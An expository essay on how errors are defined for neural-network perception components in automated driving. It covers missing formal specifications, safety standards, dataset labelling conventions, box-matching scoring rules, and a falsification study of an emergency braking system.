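# How errors are defined for learned perception components that have no formal specification

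## Why learned perception components have no formal specification

An automatic emergency braking system applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver when the car gets too close to something ahead. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a simple version. A camera films the road, and a neural network checks each image for a car or other obstacle ahead. A controller then uses the network's output, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to set the acceleration and braking. Braking changes the car's position, which changes the next image. The system is required to keep the car more than 5 metres from any obstacle ahead at all times.

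The camera and network together form a perception component, the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the world. Engineers trained the network on images paired with the right answers. A learning algorithm adjusted the network until its answers mostly matched the right ones, without a programmer writing rules for what a car looks like.

The 5-metre requirement can serve as a formal specification, which is a mathematically exact statement of required behaviour that a program can check. A few lines of code can check whether the car met it from a record of the distances during a drive. Nobody has a comparable statement for the network. A safety analysis still has to treat some of the network's outputs as errors, and the rule for deciding which ones is its error specification.

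A false negative occurs when the network misses a car, so the system may fail to brake. A false positive occurs when the network reports a car on an empty road, so the system may brake hard needlessly. How much either error matters depends on the situation. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note in *The missing link* that both kinds may be hazardous close to the vehicle and benign far from it. They call an error benign if it does not lead the system to violate its safety requirement.

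The 5-metre rule is a system-level requirement because it concerns the whole vehicle in its surroundings. A demand on the network alone, such as finding every car in an image, is a component-level requirement. The two are hard to connect. Salay and colleagues cite a published template for safety arguments that includes a sample claim at each level. The system-level claim allows an average of at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the component-level claim is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

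### The correct output as an assumed function

The same paper formally defines what it means for a perception component to be wrong. Let X be the set of possible inputs (for the braking system, every image the camera could produce) and Y the set of possible outputs (say, sets of boxes drawn around cars). A perception task is a function T: X → Y that maps each input x to its true output T(x), the ground truth. A component is another function, C: X → Y, that its developers intend to approximate T. A misperception is a pair (x, C(x)) for which C(x) ≠ T(x).

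Suppose x shows a car 20 metres ahead. T(x) then contains one box, around that car. If C(x) contains no box, the pair is a misperception, specifically a false negative. If x instead shows an empty road, T(x) is the empty set, and any box in C(x) is a false positive.

This definition is exact, but it gives the form of an error specification without its content. Nobody can apply it, because it takes T as given and no one has ever written T down for cars or pedestrians. If someone could, there would be little reason to train a network, because a programmer could implement T directly. Listing T case by case is also infeasible. Dreossi and colleagues count 256^(1000×600×3) possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

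It also leaves out some decisions. Writing T as a function implies that every image has exactly one correct output, but someone has to decide whether T(x) contains a box for a car almost wholly hidden behind a lorry, or for a car pictured on an advertising hoarding. Read literally, C(x) ≠ T(x) also treats a box that is one pixel too wide as an error equal to missing a car altogether. Salay and colleagues partly address this by sorting misperceptions into patterns, such as all those that include a missed object within 20 metres of the vehicle. The patterns separate grave errors from trivial ones, but each is still a set of outputs that are wrong relative to T(x), so an analyst needs the ground truth to apply one.

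Requirements written in ordinary engineering prose have the same gap. One example, quoted from earlier work on pedestrian detection, reads, "Position of pedestrians shall be determined within 50 cm of actual position". The tolerance is precise, but the requirement doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian or how to establish the actual position.

### Why safety engineering needs a specification

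ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which means preventing harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Under the standard, engineers first analyse the vehicle's hazards and set safety goals to mitigate them. They refine these goals into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then hardware and software requirements. Each goal has a risk class from A (lowest) to D (highest), which determines how rigorous the later work must be. At every stage, engineers check the result against the specification from the previous stage. Finally, they assemble a safety case, a documented argument that traces the finished software back to the hazards.

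Each stage of development must have something to check against. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) observes, following Spanfelner et al., that the standard assumes a full specification of component behaviour, refined step by step. Aerospace practice rests on the same assumption. The paper acknowledges that a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract but can be complete at its own level, and engineers can easily trace it to a hazard. For a learned component, the assumption fails one step further down, when someone has to specify what counts as identifying a pedestrian.

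Salay and Czarnecki (2018) suggest in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that there may be no complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. A vehicle that moves among people has to work with human categories such as "pedestrian", and they cite evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest.

Salay and Czarnecki also show how hard it is to specify what a pedestrian is. A sufficient condition might be having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, in a standing posture. Anything in an image that meets this condition is very probably a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair does not meet it. A necessary condition might be standing less than 8 feet tall, but that excludes very little. Salay and Czarnecki add the words "with high likelihood" to both conditions. The first needs this qualification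 because a shop-window mannequin also meets it, so it is not strictly sufficient.

The first condition defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head". To check the condition on an array of pixels, a program needs definitions of those words too, and they are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this further obstacle the grounding problem. They see promise in replacing the words with a wire-frame model of the body that a program can fit to an image, but they add that developers still train such models partly from examples, so some of the specification would itself be learned.

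Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that a training set can serve as the specification, even though it pairs inputs with correct outputs. Their main reason seems decisive. A specification is valuable for safety because it constrains a potentially infinite set of cases. A training set is finite, nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the vehicle will meet, and it places no constraint on the output for an image outside it. A network that memorised every training image and answered at random on all others would therefore satisfy such a specification.

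For a similar reason, the training process cannot count as verification. Training pushes the network towards agreement with the training set, so their later agreement is not independent evidence that the network is correct. Salay and Czarnecki list other weaknesses: a network may learn incidental details of its training images, even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations because these are often rare, and road conditions may drift away from those in the data over time. Calling any of these a defect requires a standard of correctness outside the data.

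In the same report, Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much is lost. They judged which of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends remain usable under a given condition, counted each highly recommended method double, and averaged the scores over the four risk classes.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
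| Specification available, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Almost all of the standard's testing methods still apply when engineers cannot see how a component works, but only about half apply when they do not know what the component should do. A neural network that detects cars usually meets both conditions, and the table has no row for that combination. The figures also depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. They show how many of the standard's methods require a specification, not how unsafe a vehicle would be without one.

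*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists a "specification bottleneck" as its first research challenge, because safety requirements for systems with learned parts are scattered across regulations, incident reports, expert knowledge and unstated expectations, and are rarely written as complete formal specifications.

### Specifying the vehicle instead of the network

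One of the two main responses to the missing specification is to do without it. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) judge that a formal specification for a learned component is hard to write, and "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", meaning that the component has to match human performance. They propose that engineers precisely specify the behaviour of the entire system, or at least of some larger part of it that they can specify, instead of insisting on an exact specification for the component.

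The braking system shows the appeal of this. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write its requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for properties of quantities that change over time:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

The letter G means "at all times", AV is the automated vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and of an object in its environment, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. With Δ set to 5 metres, the formula is close to the requirement in the running example. It has no terms for images or the appearance of cars. People can agree on whether two objects came within 5 metres of each other even if they disagree about whether a blurred shape counts as a car. The same survey stresses that not all misclassifications are equally important, and the formula is consistent with this. If the network misses a distant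 car in one image and finds it in the next, and the car stays a safe distance away throughout, the requirement holds.

For the component itself, Seshia and colleagues would accept a "likely" specification, which need not be exact and is used for testing. In 2017 they suggested but did not demonstrate obtaining one by specification mining, a family of techniques that infer a specification from observed behaviour and other artefacts. But if the mined behaviour is the network's own, the inferred specification may include the network's mistakes as requirements.

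Dropping the component's specification makes it harder to verify the system in pieces. Engineers usually verify a large system by proving each piece correct under stated assumptions about the others, then combining the proofs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) lists this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, among the things that specifications make possible, along with unit tests and modular design. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their survey. They can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system-level requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. When a simulated car comes within 5 metres of an obstacle, engineers cannot tell from the formula alone whether the network, the controller or the brakes were at fault. To attribute the fault to the network,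 they must know what it should have reported, which again requires T unless the scene came from a simulator, whose own record can supply the label.

The system-level requirement is also less complete than its formula suggests. It specifies exactly what must hold, but not much about the conditions under which it must hold. Seshia and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can define all the relevant variables for a vehicle in rush-hour city traffic. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, go further and call it inherently impossible to define such a vehicle's operating conditions completely. Even on a motorway, where designers know the typical objects and their typical behaviour, a cyclist may appear illegally. This incompleteness differs from the network's, because the distance rule remains clear in unforeseen situations.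 But a proof that the rule holds covers only the situations in the model.

### Partial specifications and requirements on the data

Salay and Czarnecki instead keep a specification for the component but require less of it. They would first have developers justify using machine learning at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is hard to specify completely, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" is not, and a programmed component with radar or lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) can meet it. Because every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement is stronger, and it is enough for avoiding collisions. It is insufficient only when the kind of object matters, as when a vehicle can no longer avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to determine which one is a person.

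Where learning is unavoidable, they would replace the demand for a complete specification with two documents. One contains the strongest partial specification the developers can find. The other sets requirements for the training, validation and test data, including adequate coverage of the inputs the component may receive.

A partial specification is a formal constraint on every input-output pair. In its basic form, it requires the output to satisfy a stated postcondition whenever the input satisfies a stated precondition. Unlike a complete specification, which permits exactly one output for each legal input, a partial one may permit several. One example is a maximum height for pedestrians, which was 9 feet in the 2017 paper and 8 feet a year later, so the threshold is evidently a matter of judgement. Another requires pedestrians to be within a set distance of the road. Developers can also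 require the output to stay the same under certain changes to the image. They can use such constraints to check the data, choose a type of network, guide training, verify the finished network and monitor its outputs on the road.

This approach is useful because even a crude rule about height applies to images that nobody has collected yet, which no training set does. Its weakness is that a partial specification can only identify an output as an error if it forbids that output. A network that never reports a pedestrian always satisfies the height rule. Necessary conditions like this can reveal false positives, but revealing false negatives requires sufficient conditions, which run into the grounding problem. This gap matters for an emergency brake, where a missed car is the more obvious danger. The requirements on data are meant to help fill it, using coverage as a substitute for completeness,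 and they bring the analysis back to finite sets of examples and to whoever decides what the right answers in them are.

Newer standards acknowledge the problem but do not supply the missing function T. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) extends safety engineering to hazards that arise without a system fault, including those caused by a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, and it identifies machine learning as a relevant case. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds guidance on deriving safety requirements for learned components and their data sets. However, it states that the field is too broad and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to be possible, and it leaves each project to build its own safety argument.

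## How labels and scoring rules define an error

Developers use labels in place of the missing function T. A labeller looks at a recorded image and notes what the component should have reported. An analyst then counts the component's output as an error if it differs from the label.

The simplest case is a network that only has to answer whether there is a car ahead. Suppose engineers test it on 1,000 images, and labellers have found a car in 100 of them. A confusion matrix is a table that counts every combination of label and output:

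| | Network reports a car | Network reports no car |
|---|---|---|
| Label: car | 80 | 20 |
| Label: no car | 10 | 890 |

The error rate is the share of images on which the label and the output differ (here 30 of 1,000, or 3 per cent). Recall is the share of labelled cars that the network reported (80 of 100, or 0.80). Precision is the share of its reports that agree with a label (80 of 90, or about 0.89). False negatives lower recall, and false positives lower precision.

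For a network that draws boxes around objects, there is no count of true negatives, because nobody can count the boxes that the network rightly did not draw. Benchmarks therefore use precision and recall instead of an error rate. Both still depend on the list of classes, the labellers' instructions, and how closely a box has to match a label. Changing any of these can turn a correct output into an error, even if the network stays the same.

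### The list of classes

nuScenes is a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, explain that its labellers sorted objects into 23 classes. The detection benchmark scores only ten. It merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian", and it leaves out wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices such as scooters. A detector that overlooks a person in a wheelchair therefore commits no error under this benchmark. A detector that reports a pedestrian there does commit one, because a prediction can match only a label of the same class, and there is none. For an emergency brake it should be the other way round.

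Merging classes can hide errors on the rarer ones. The *data card nuScenes*, an unofficial summary of the dataset, lists 208,240 boxes around adults and 2,066 around children. If both are scored as one pedestrian class and the test images have a similar mix, a detector could miss every child and lose only about one percentage point of recall.

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a dataset with a much shorter list of classes. Its boxes in camera images cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and its lidar boxes add signs. If a network reports a bus as a car, the output is correct under Waymo's box classes, since both are vehicles, but under the nuScenes classes it counts as a missed bus and a false detection of a car. Waymo also labels individual lidar points, with 23 categories that do separate cars from buses, so whether the output is an error can depend on which labels are used, even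 within one dataset.

A list can also lack a class. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) quotes a head of research whose team had used an American list with no trams. A labeller who meets a tram must then label it as a bus, label it as something else or leave it out, and each choice makes a different output count as correct. Marko and colleagues consider such gaps unavoidable. A finite specification has to divide the surroundings into relevant and irrelevant parts, they argue, but every division is wrong somewhere because anything physically possible can happen on a road. Their argument concerns a vehicle's operating conditions, but it applies equally well to a class list.

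### Annotation instructions and the labeller's judgement

Labellers need more than a class name to decide which objects belong to the class. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about how automotive teams write annotation requirements. One of its examples of a vague definition is a pedestrian class that leaves unclear whether construction workers count. The same group's paper on annotation quality lists the same interviewees, so it is not independent evidence. In it, a researcher recalls a project with similar doubts about a pedestrian on a scooter. Labellers were told to label "relevant" pedestrians without a strict definition of relevance, and they interpreted the word differently.

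Whether an object gets a label can also depend on where it is. Scale annotated nuScenes, and the *Introduction* to its labelling service restricts the standard labels to objects outside cars and buildings. A person behind a shop window gets no box under this rule, so a detector that reports the person produces a false positive. A life-size figure on a poster also needs a rule, because it looks like a pedestrian in a camera image and like a flat panel in lidar data. An annotation specialist interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), a study with 19 participants from five companies in the Swedish car industry, said that labellers get stuck when the instructions do not cover a case.

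Labellers who agree that something is a pedestrian may still draw different boxes. Scale's standard pedestrian box is large enough for all the limbs and slight changes of posture, but customers can order a box only as wide as the torso. Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*, the documentation of another labelling company, gives an example rule that boxes around cars should exclude the side mirrors. A network that reproduced such labels perfectly would report every car as narrower than it is. The difference may be harmless in emergency braking but matter a good deal when the vehicle passes close to a parked van. One engineer in the annotation-quality interviews warned against "optimistic" boxes because underestimating an object's size causes trouble in collision avoidance.

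Some labels record only a convention. A traffic barrier has no front, so the nuScenes team defined its front as the longer side facing the main road, and the benchmark's orientation labels for barriers follow that definition.

Longer instructions are not an easy remedy. A perception expert told Saeeda and colleagues that labellers should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines, and a data scientist in the same interviews thought it contradictory to ask for guidelines that are both concise and complete. Labellers use their own judgement where the guidelines are incomplete. At one company in the study by Heyn and colleagues, the serious problem was inconsistent classes rather than boxes a few pixels out of place. Hundreds of people had read the specification differently, so objects of the same type had one class in one image and another in the next. Another interviewee did not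 know whether labellers should choose a label in doubtful cases or mark the object as unclear. The choice affects the error count, because a forced guess becomes ground truth and a detector that guesses differently is then counted as wrong.

Rules also change during a project. One interviewee asked for versioning so that the team would know which version of the rules applied to each batch of images. Without versioning, an analyst may be counting errors under two definitions at once.

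These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often labels are wrong, which other researchers have measured directly. They also show how much is left for the labelling instructions to define. A supplier told Heyn and colleagues that customers typically send him abstract requirements such as to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Whether a component meets that requirement depends on what the labellers boxed as pedestrians.

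### Matching boxes to labels

A predicted box almost never matches the label exactly, so a scoring rule has to set how much difference is acceptable. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose a person's label is a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 15 pixels sideways. The boxes share 25 × 100 = 2,500 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,500 = 5,500 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 2,500/5,500, or about 0.45. If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the prediction counts as a false positive and the labelled person counts as a false negative. If the threshold is 0.4, the prediction matches the label and neither error is counted.

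The braking decision may well be the same in both cases. If the box contains a standing person 1.7 metres tall, 15 pixels correspond to about 26 centimetres. A person in the middle of the lane is a reason to brake either way, so the shift matters only near the edge of the car's path. It is also well within the 50-centimetre tolerance of the pedestrian requirement in the previous section, so the same output can satisfy a written safety requirement and still count as two errors on a benchmark.

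For two boxes of equal size and width w, a sideways shift of s gives

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s).

At a threshold of 0.5, s = w/3, so the tolerated shift is a third of the object's width, whatever the distance. That is about 20 centimetres for a pedestrian and more than 80 centimetres for a lorry 2.5 metres wide. These tolerances follow from the ratio, not from an analysis of when a car should brake.

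KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, uses IoU between three-dimensional boxes. *CenterNet3D* (2020) gives KITTI's thresholds as 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) evaluates cars on KITTI at both 0.7 and 0.5, so it uses two definitions of a missed car.

nuScenes abandoned IoU for matching. Its rule compares only the centres of the two boxes, as seen from above, and accepts a match if they lie closer together than a set distance. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains that an object with a small footprint, such as a pedestrian or a bicycle, can have an IoU of zero after a small error in position. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that the rule separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which sparse lidar data often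 cannot support. The benchmark applies four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and averages the results, so a box 1.5 metres off is an error at two of them and correct at the other two.

The two kinds of rule can give opposite results for the same prediction. In each invented case below, the prediction is correct except for what the first column describes.

| Prediction | IoU | Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 | Centre distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m |
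|---|---|---|---|
| Car 4.5 m long, placed 0.9 m too far forward | 0.67 | Error at 0.7, match at 0.5 | Error at 0.5 m, match at the rest |
| Pedestrian 0.6 m wide, placed 0.7 m to one side | 0 | Error at both | Error at 0.5 m, match at the rest |
| Bus 12 m long, reported as 5 m long | 0.42 | Error at both | Match at all four |

The bus is the worrying case because, if it is directly ahead, its rear end is 3.5 metres closer than the component reports, even though its centre is in the right place. A controller using that report to keep a 5-metre gap would leave only 1.5 metres. nuScenes measures size errors separately, after it has accepted the match.

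Other rules relax the tolerance in one direction only. Fong and colleagues describe a metric for single-camera detectors that penalizes errors in estimated depth less, since these are hard to avoid with one camera. Under this metric, single-camera detectors can even outperform detectors that use lidar. This may be a fair way to compare cameras, but emergency braking depends most on depth.

The order of matching can also affect which errors are counted. According to *Diffusion-Based Particle-DETR for BEV Perception* (2023), nuScenes scoring matches predictions to labels greedily, pairing them one at a time without revisiting earlier pairs. For example, two pedestrians might stand on a line at 0 and 1 metre, with predictions at 0.6 and 1.4 metres. With a distance limit of 1 metre, each prediction could be matched to a different pedestrian. But if the scoring program handles the prediction at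 0.6 metres first, it pairs it with the nearer pedestrian, at 1 metre. The prediction at 1.4 metres is then too far from the remaining pedestrian, so the benchmark records a false negative and a false positive.

### The confidence threshold

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and the system discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose engineers lower it for the car-or-no-car network, and missed cars fall from 20 to 10 while false alarms rise from 10 to 30. Recall improves from 0.80 to 0.90, but precision drops from 0.89 to 0.75 and the error rate rises from 3 to 4 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed car is compared with needless braking, which the confusion matrix does not show.

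Benchmarks usually avoid the choice by reporting average precision, the mean of the precision values that a detector reaches at different levels of recall. nuScenes averages over 100 levels of recall, then over its ten classes and four distances, to get the mean average precision (mAP). The mAP is convenient for ranking detectors, but it does not correspond to a definite list of errors. A vehicle on the road has to run its detector at a particular threshold, and an engineer cannot tell from the mAP how many pedestrians the detector misses at that threshold. Fong and colleagues similarly note that none of the metrics for tracking objects over time explicitly covers the highest recall a tracker can reach, which is essential where very few false negatives are acceptable.

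The main nuScenes score mixes in further kinds of error:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, mTP))]

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors (mTP) among the matched boxes: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as an object's activity or pose. mAP has five times the weight of each error, so a detector that loses 0.1 of mAP, perhaps by overlooking more objects, can keep the same NDS by reducing its attribute error by 0.5. Each error is capped at 1, so once the average position error reaches 1 metre, further increases do not lower the score. Fong and colleagues cite a finding that NDS correlates better than mAP with how well a vehicle plans its driving. That is a reason to prefer NDS for comparing detectors, but it does not make any particular mismatch a safety error.

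### Labels from other sensors, later frames and models

Labellers often have more information than the image the network sees. The nuScenes labellers used lidar and camera data together. They labelled two frames per second, and software interpolated boxes between those frames to speed up the work, so a label for one moment can rest on what a labeller saw a moment later. For vehicles beyond the range of the lidar, Fong and colleagues found it useful to take the sideways position from the camera, the distance from the radar, and the length, which is often not visible, from the typical size of that type of vehicle. A detector that measured the true length of an unusually short lorry would disagree with such a label.

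Extra information makes labels more accurate about the world, but it also changes what counts as an error. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that nuScenes includes objects that the lidar or radar detected but the cameras could not see, so a camera-only detector is penalised for missing them. Salay and colleagues define the ground truth as a function T of the input. Suppose two scenes produce identical camera images of a parked lorry, but only one scene has a pedestrian hidden behind it. Labels based on lidar from another angle, or on later frames, would differ between the two images. No function of the image, including T, can match both sets of labels, so any camera-based component must be wrong on at least one of them.

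Waymo instead labels camera and lidar data independently, and its camera boxes cover only the visible parts of an object. This keeps the standard closer to what the camera could show, but it can penalize a network for correctly inferring the hidden parts. If a parked car leaves only 16 pixels of a pedestrian's 40-pixel width visible, a network that correctly infers the whole body draws a box with an IoU of 0.4 against the label. At a threshold of 0.5, that counts as an error, though the full box is arguably more useful to a controller.

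I would not call either standard the right one for safety in general, because they answer different questions.

A pedestrian hidden behind a lorry is in danger whether or not the camera could see them, so an analysis of the whole vehicle must count the missed detection as an error. There is less reason to count it in an analysis of the network alone, because the remedy is another sensor or a slower approach to the lorry rather than a change to the network.

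Programs produce some labels with little or no human drawing. Two extensions of nuScenes divide the space around the car into small cubes and label each one with what occupies it, if anything. Fong and colleagues describe an automatic process that produces the ground truth by combining lidar sweeps from different moments, tracing rays to find which cubes the cameras can see, and then filling in the remaining gaps. The labels that fill these gaps are estimates, so a component that disagrees with them may be right.

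When a trained model writes the labels, a component's output counts as correct if it agrees with that model, so mistakes that both make are not counted. Suppose a set of scenes contains 1,000 pedestrians. The labelling model misses 50 of them, and the component under test misses 60, including 40 that the model also missed. Against the model's 950 labels, the component misses only 20, so its measured miss rate is 2.1 per cent, while its true miss rate is 6 per cent. The 10 pedestrians that the component found and the model missed count as false positives. Networks trained on similar data are likely to share many of their mistakes, which makes this distortion worse.

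There is still a good case for model-generated labels, because a labelling model can run slowly, use every sensor and look at later frames. It may therefore be more reliable than the component in the car, and even than a tired labeller with a time limit. The practitioners in Saeeda and colleagues' study of annotation requirements favoured using models to draft labels for people to correct. But a researcher in the annotation-quality interviews described labellers who trusted the tool too much and "rubber-stamped" its output, so a labeller's approval is weak evidence that a draft is right. A stronger check is to have people label a sample of the images without seeing the model's boxes, and compare their labels with the model's.

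## Safety analysis that leaves misclassification undefined

A labelled test set shows which outputs a network gets wrong, but not which of those errors could cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues start from the crash instead. They use falsification, which searches for a run of a system that violates its specification, and they specify only the braking system as a whole. Their procedure still requires a program to sort the network's outputs into right and wrong, and the paper mentions the rule for doing this only in passing.

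### A requirement with a margin

In their main experiment, a simulated car drives towards a stationary vehicle, and the requirement is that the two never collide:

G(¬(dist(t) ≤ 0))

Here dist(t) is the distance between them at time t, ¬ means "not", and G means "at all times". Signal temporal logic also has symbols for "eventually" and "until", and engineers can attach a time limit to each. For example, they could require the brakes to engage within one second of the distance falling below 20 metres.

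Besides a verdict of true or false, the logic assigns each run a number called its robustness. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. For the no-collision formula, the robustness ρ is the smallest distance reached during the run:

ρ = min over t of dist(t)

A car that stops 8 metres short of the vehicle has a robustness of 8. A search program can use this number to choose its next test. If starting at 20 mph gives 8 and starting at 22 mph gives 5, it makes sense to try 24 mph. Dreossi and colleagues used an existing program called Breach, which looks for inputs that push the robustness below zero.

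The inputs are the starting speed (0 to 40 mph), the starting distance (0 to 60 metres) and the camera image. Breach can search the speeds and distances thoroughly, but there are far too many possible images to search that way, so the method handles them separately.

### The region of uncertainty

Dreossi and colleagues first replace the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right. The simulator already has a record of the vehicle ahead, so it can supply the right answer without producing an image. Breach then works out which combinations of speed and distance are safe. The researchers repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong. The region of uncertainty is the set of starts that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second:

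U_rou = U⁺ \ U⁻

U⁺ is the set of starting states that are safe when the classifier is always right, U⁻ is the set of those that are safe when it is always wrong, and the backslash means "without".

| With the always-right classifier | With the always-wrong classifier | Treatment of that start |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Left out, because the network's errors should not matter |
| Safe | Crash | In the region of uncertainty |
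| Crash | Crash or safe | Reported as a failure that better perception would not prevent |

In the simulated car, radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres, and the controller relies on the classifier only beyond that distance. A start at 20 metres is therefore outside the region, whatever the network outputs.

The subtraction assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is at least as dangerous as one that is sometimes wrong, which may not be true. For example, a controller might treat a detection as a false alarm if it vanishes in the next image, and then ignore the radar for two seconds. The car avoids a crash if the classifier is always right, because it brakes early, and also if the classifier is always wrong, because the radar stops it in time. But a network that detects the vehicle in one image and misses it in the next could cause a crash from the same starting state,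 which the method has left out of the region.

For a search, this means only that some crashes may go unfound, but it would matter more for a proof. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their framework could also prove a system safe, if engineers had a tool that could verify the two simplified systems and a systematic way to cover the region. The engineers would also have to show that no mixture of right and wrong outputs is worse than the two extremes. The researchers also allow skipping the always-wrong classifier and treating the whole of U⁺ as the region. They allow this for simplicity, but it is also more cautious because it does not depend on the assumption, though it leaves more images to examine.

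### "Always wrong" with more than two classes

When the only answers are "car" and "no car", each image has exactly one wrong answer, so there is only one always-wrong classifier. Dreossi and colleagues consider only two classes and state that this loses no generality, which seems doubtful for this step of the method.

Suppose the classes are "car", "pedestrian" and "empty road", and there is a pedestrian ahead. A classifier that always answers "car" and one that always answers "empty road" are both always wrong, but the vehicle brakes with the first and hits the pedestrian with the second. Whether this starting state belongs to the region of uncertainty therefore depends on which wrong answer the analyst chose. The analyst can safely leave a starting state out of the region only if every possible sequence of wrong answers is harmless. With k classes and n images, there are (k − 1)ⁿ sequences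 of wrong answers, so three classes and 100 images give 2¹⁰⁰.

Turning the three classes into three yes-or-no questions does not solve this. For a pedestrian, the right answers are "not a car", "a pedestrian" and "not an empty road". Reversing all three gives "a car", "not a pedestrian" and "an empty road", but a classifier that chooses one class cannot choose both car and empty road.

The difficulty is greater for a component that outputs a distance or a box. If the true distance is 40 metres, an output of 40.01 is wrong, but a component that was always wrong by a centimetre would cause no crashes. For the pessimistic case to be useful, someone has to define how wrong the output may be, so the method avoids specifying the network's errors only when the output is a single yes or no.

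### Finding the wrong outputs

The next step is to examine the real network on images that correspond to the region. Dreossi and colleagues took a picture of a two-lane desert highway, placed one car in it, and varied the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera, and the picture's brightness. Each of these three parameters runs from 0 to 1, so every picture corresponds to a point in a cube. The point (0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) is a bright one with the car far away on the right.

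The researchers mapped the cube to the road by hand. In their examples, 40 metres corresponds to 0.2 and 56 metres to 0.28, which fits a scale where 1 stands for 200 metres. The camera matters only for starting distances between 30 and 60 metres, or 0.15 to 0.30 in the cube.

To explore the cube they chose 1,000 points with a low-discrepancy sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the cube, between the share of points that fall in the box and the box's volume. In one such sequence, called a lattice, the i-th of m points is

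(i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂})

where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and the braces keep only the part after the decimal point. Random points leave clumps and gaps, and a small pocket of errors could lie in a gap.

The program generates the picture for each point and runs the network on it. It marks the point green if the network reports a car and red if it does not. The red points are the misclassifications, and this rule is the entire error specification. Nobody has to label the 1,000 pictures, because the program puts a car in every one and a report of "no car" must therefore be wrong. Dreossi and colleagues refer to such pictures as inputs "whose labels are easily inferred", though relying on them carries its own risks.

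The analysis does not specify the true-output function T, but it is restricted to images for which T is always "car". A network that output "car" for every image would therefore make no errors. The system requirement would not reveal this flaw either, because a car that brakes for no reason does not hit the vehicle ahead. To find false alarms, the analysis would need images of empty roads and a second requirement that forbids needless braking.

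### Two error rates that do not measure correctness

The experiment also produced error rates for a simplified model of each network, which a reader could easily mistake for the networks' own. The program builds this model by interpolating between the points it sampled from the cube. The model predicts from the three parameters whether the network will report a car, and analysts can use it to see where the misses cluster. The program keeps adding points until the model disagrees with the network on no more than a chosen share of new test pictures. This loop is not guaranteed to end, although the researchers report that it always did in practice.

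They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on the general-purpose image collection ImageNet. On 300 random pictures, the simplified model's error rate was 0.0867 (26 pictures) for AlexNet and 0.1733 (52 pictures) for Inception-v3.

These figures measure how well the simplified model matches the network, not whether either is correct. If the network misses a car and the simplified model predicts the miss, the picture does not count as an error. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet, although its approximation error was twice as high, so the figures rank the networks in the wrong order for detecting cars.

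### Which errors caused crashes

Finally, the researchers returned to the complete braking system and ran it with the pictures they had found. The table gives the results with AlexNet.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Picture | Robustness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Car in the middle, missed | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Car in the middle, missed | −23.86 | Crash |
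| 27 mph | 45 m | Car moved to the right | 9.09 | Safe |
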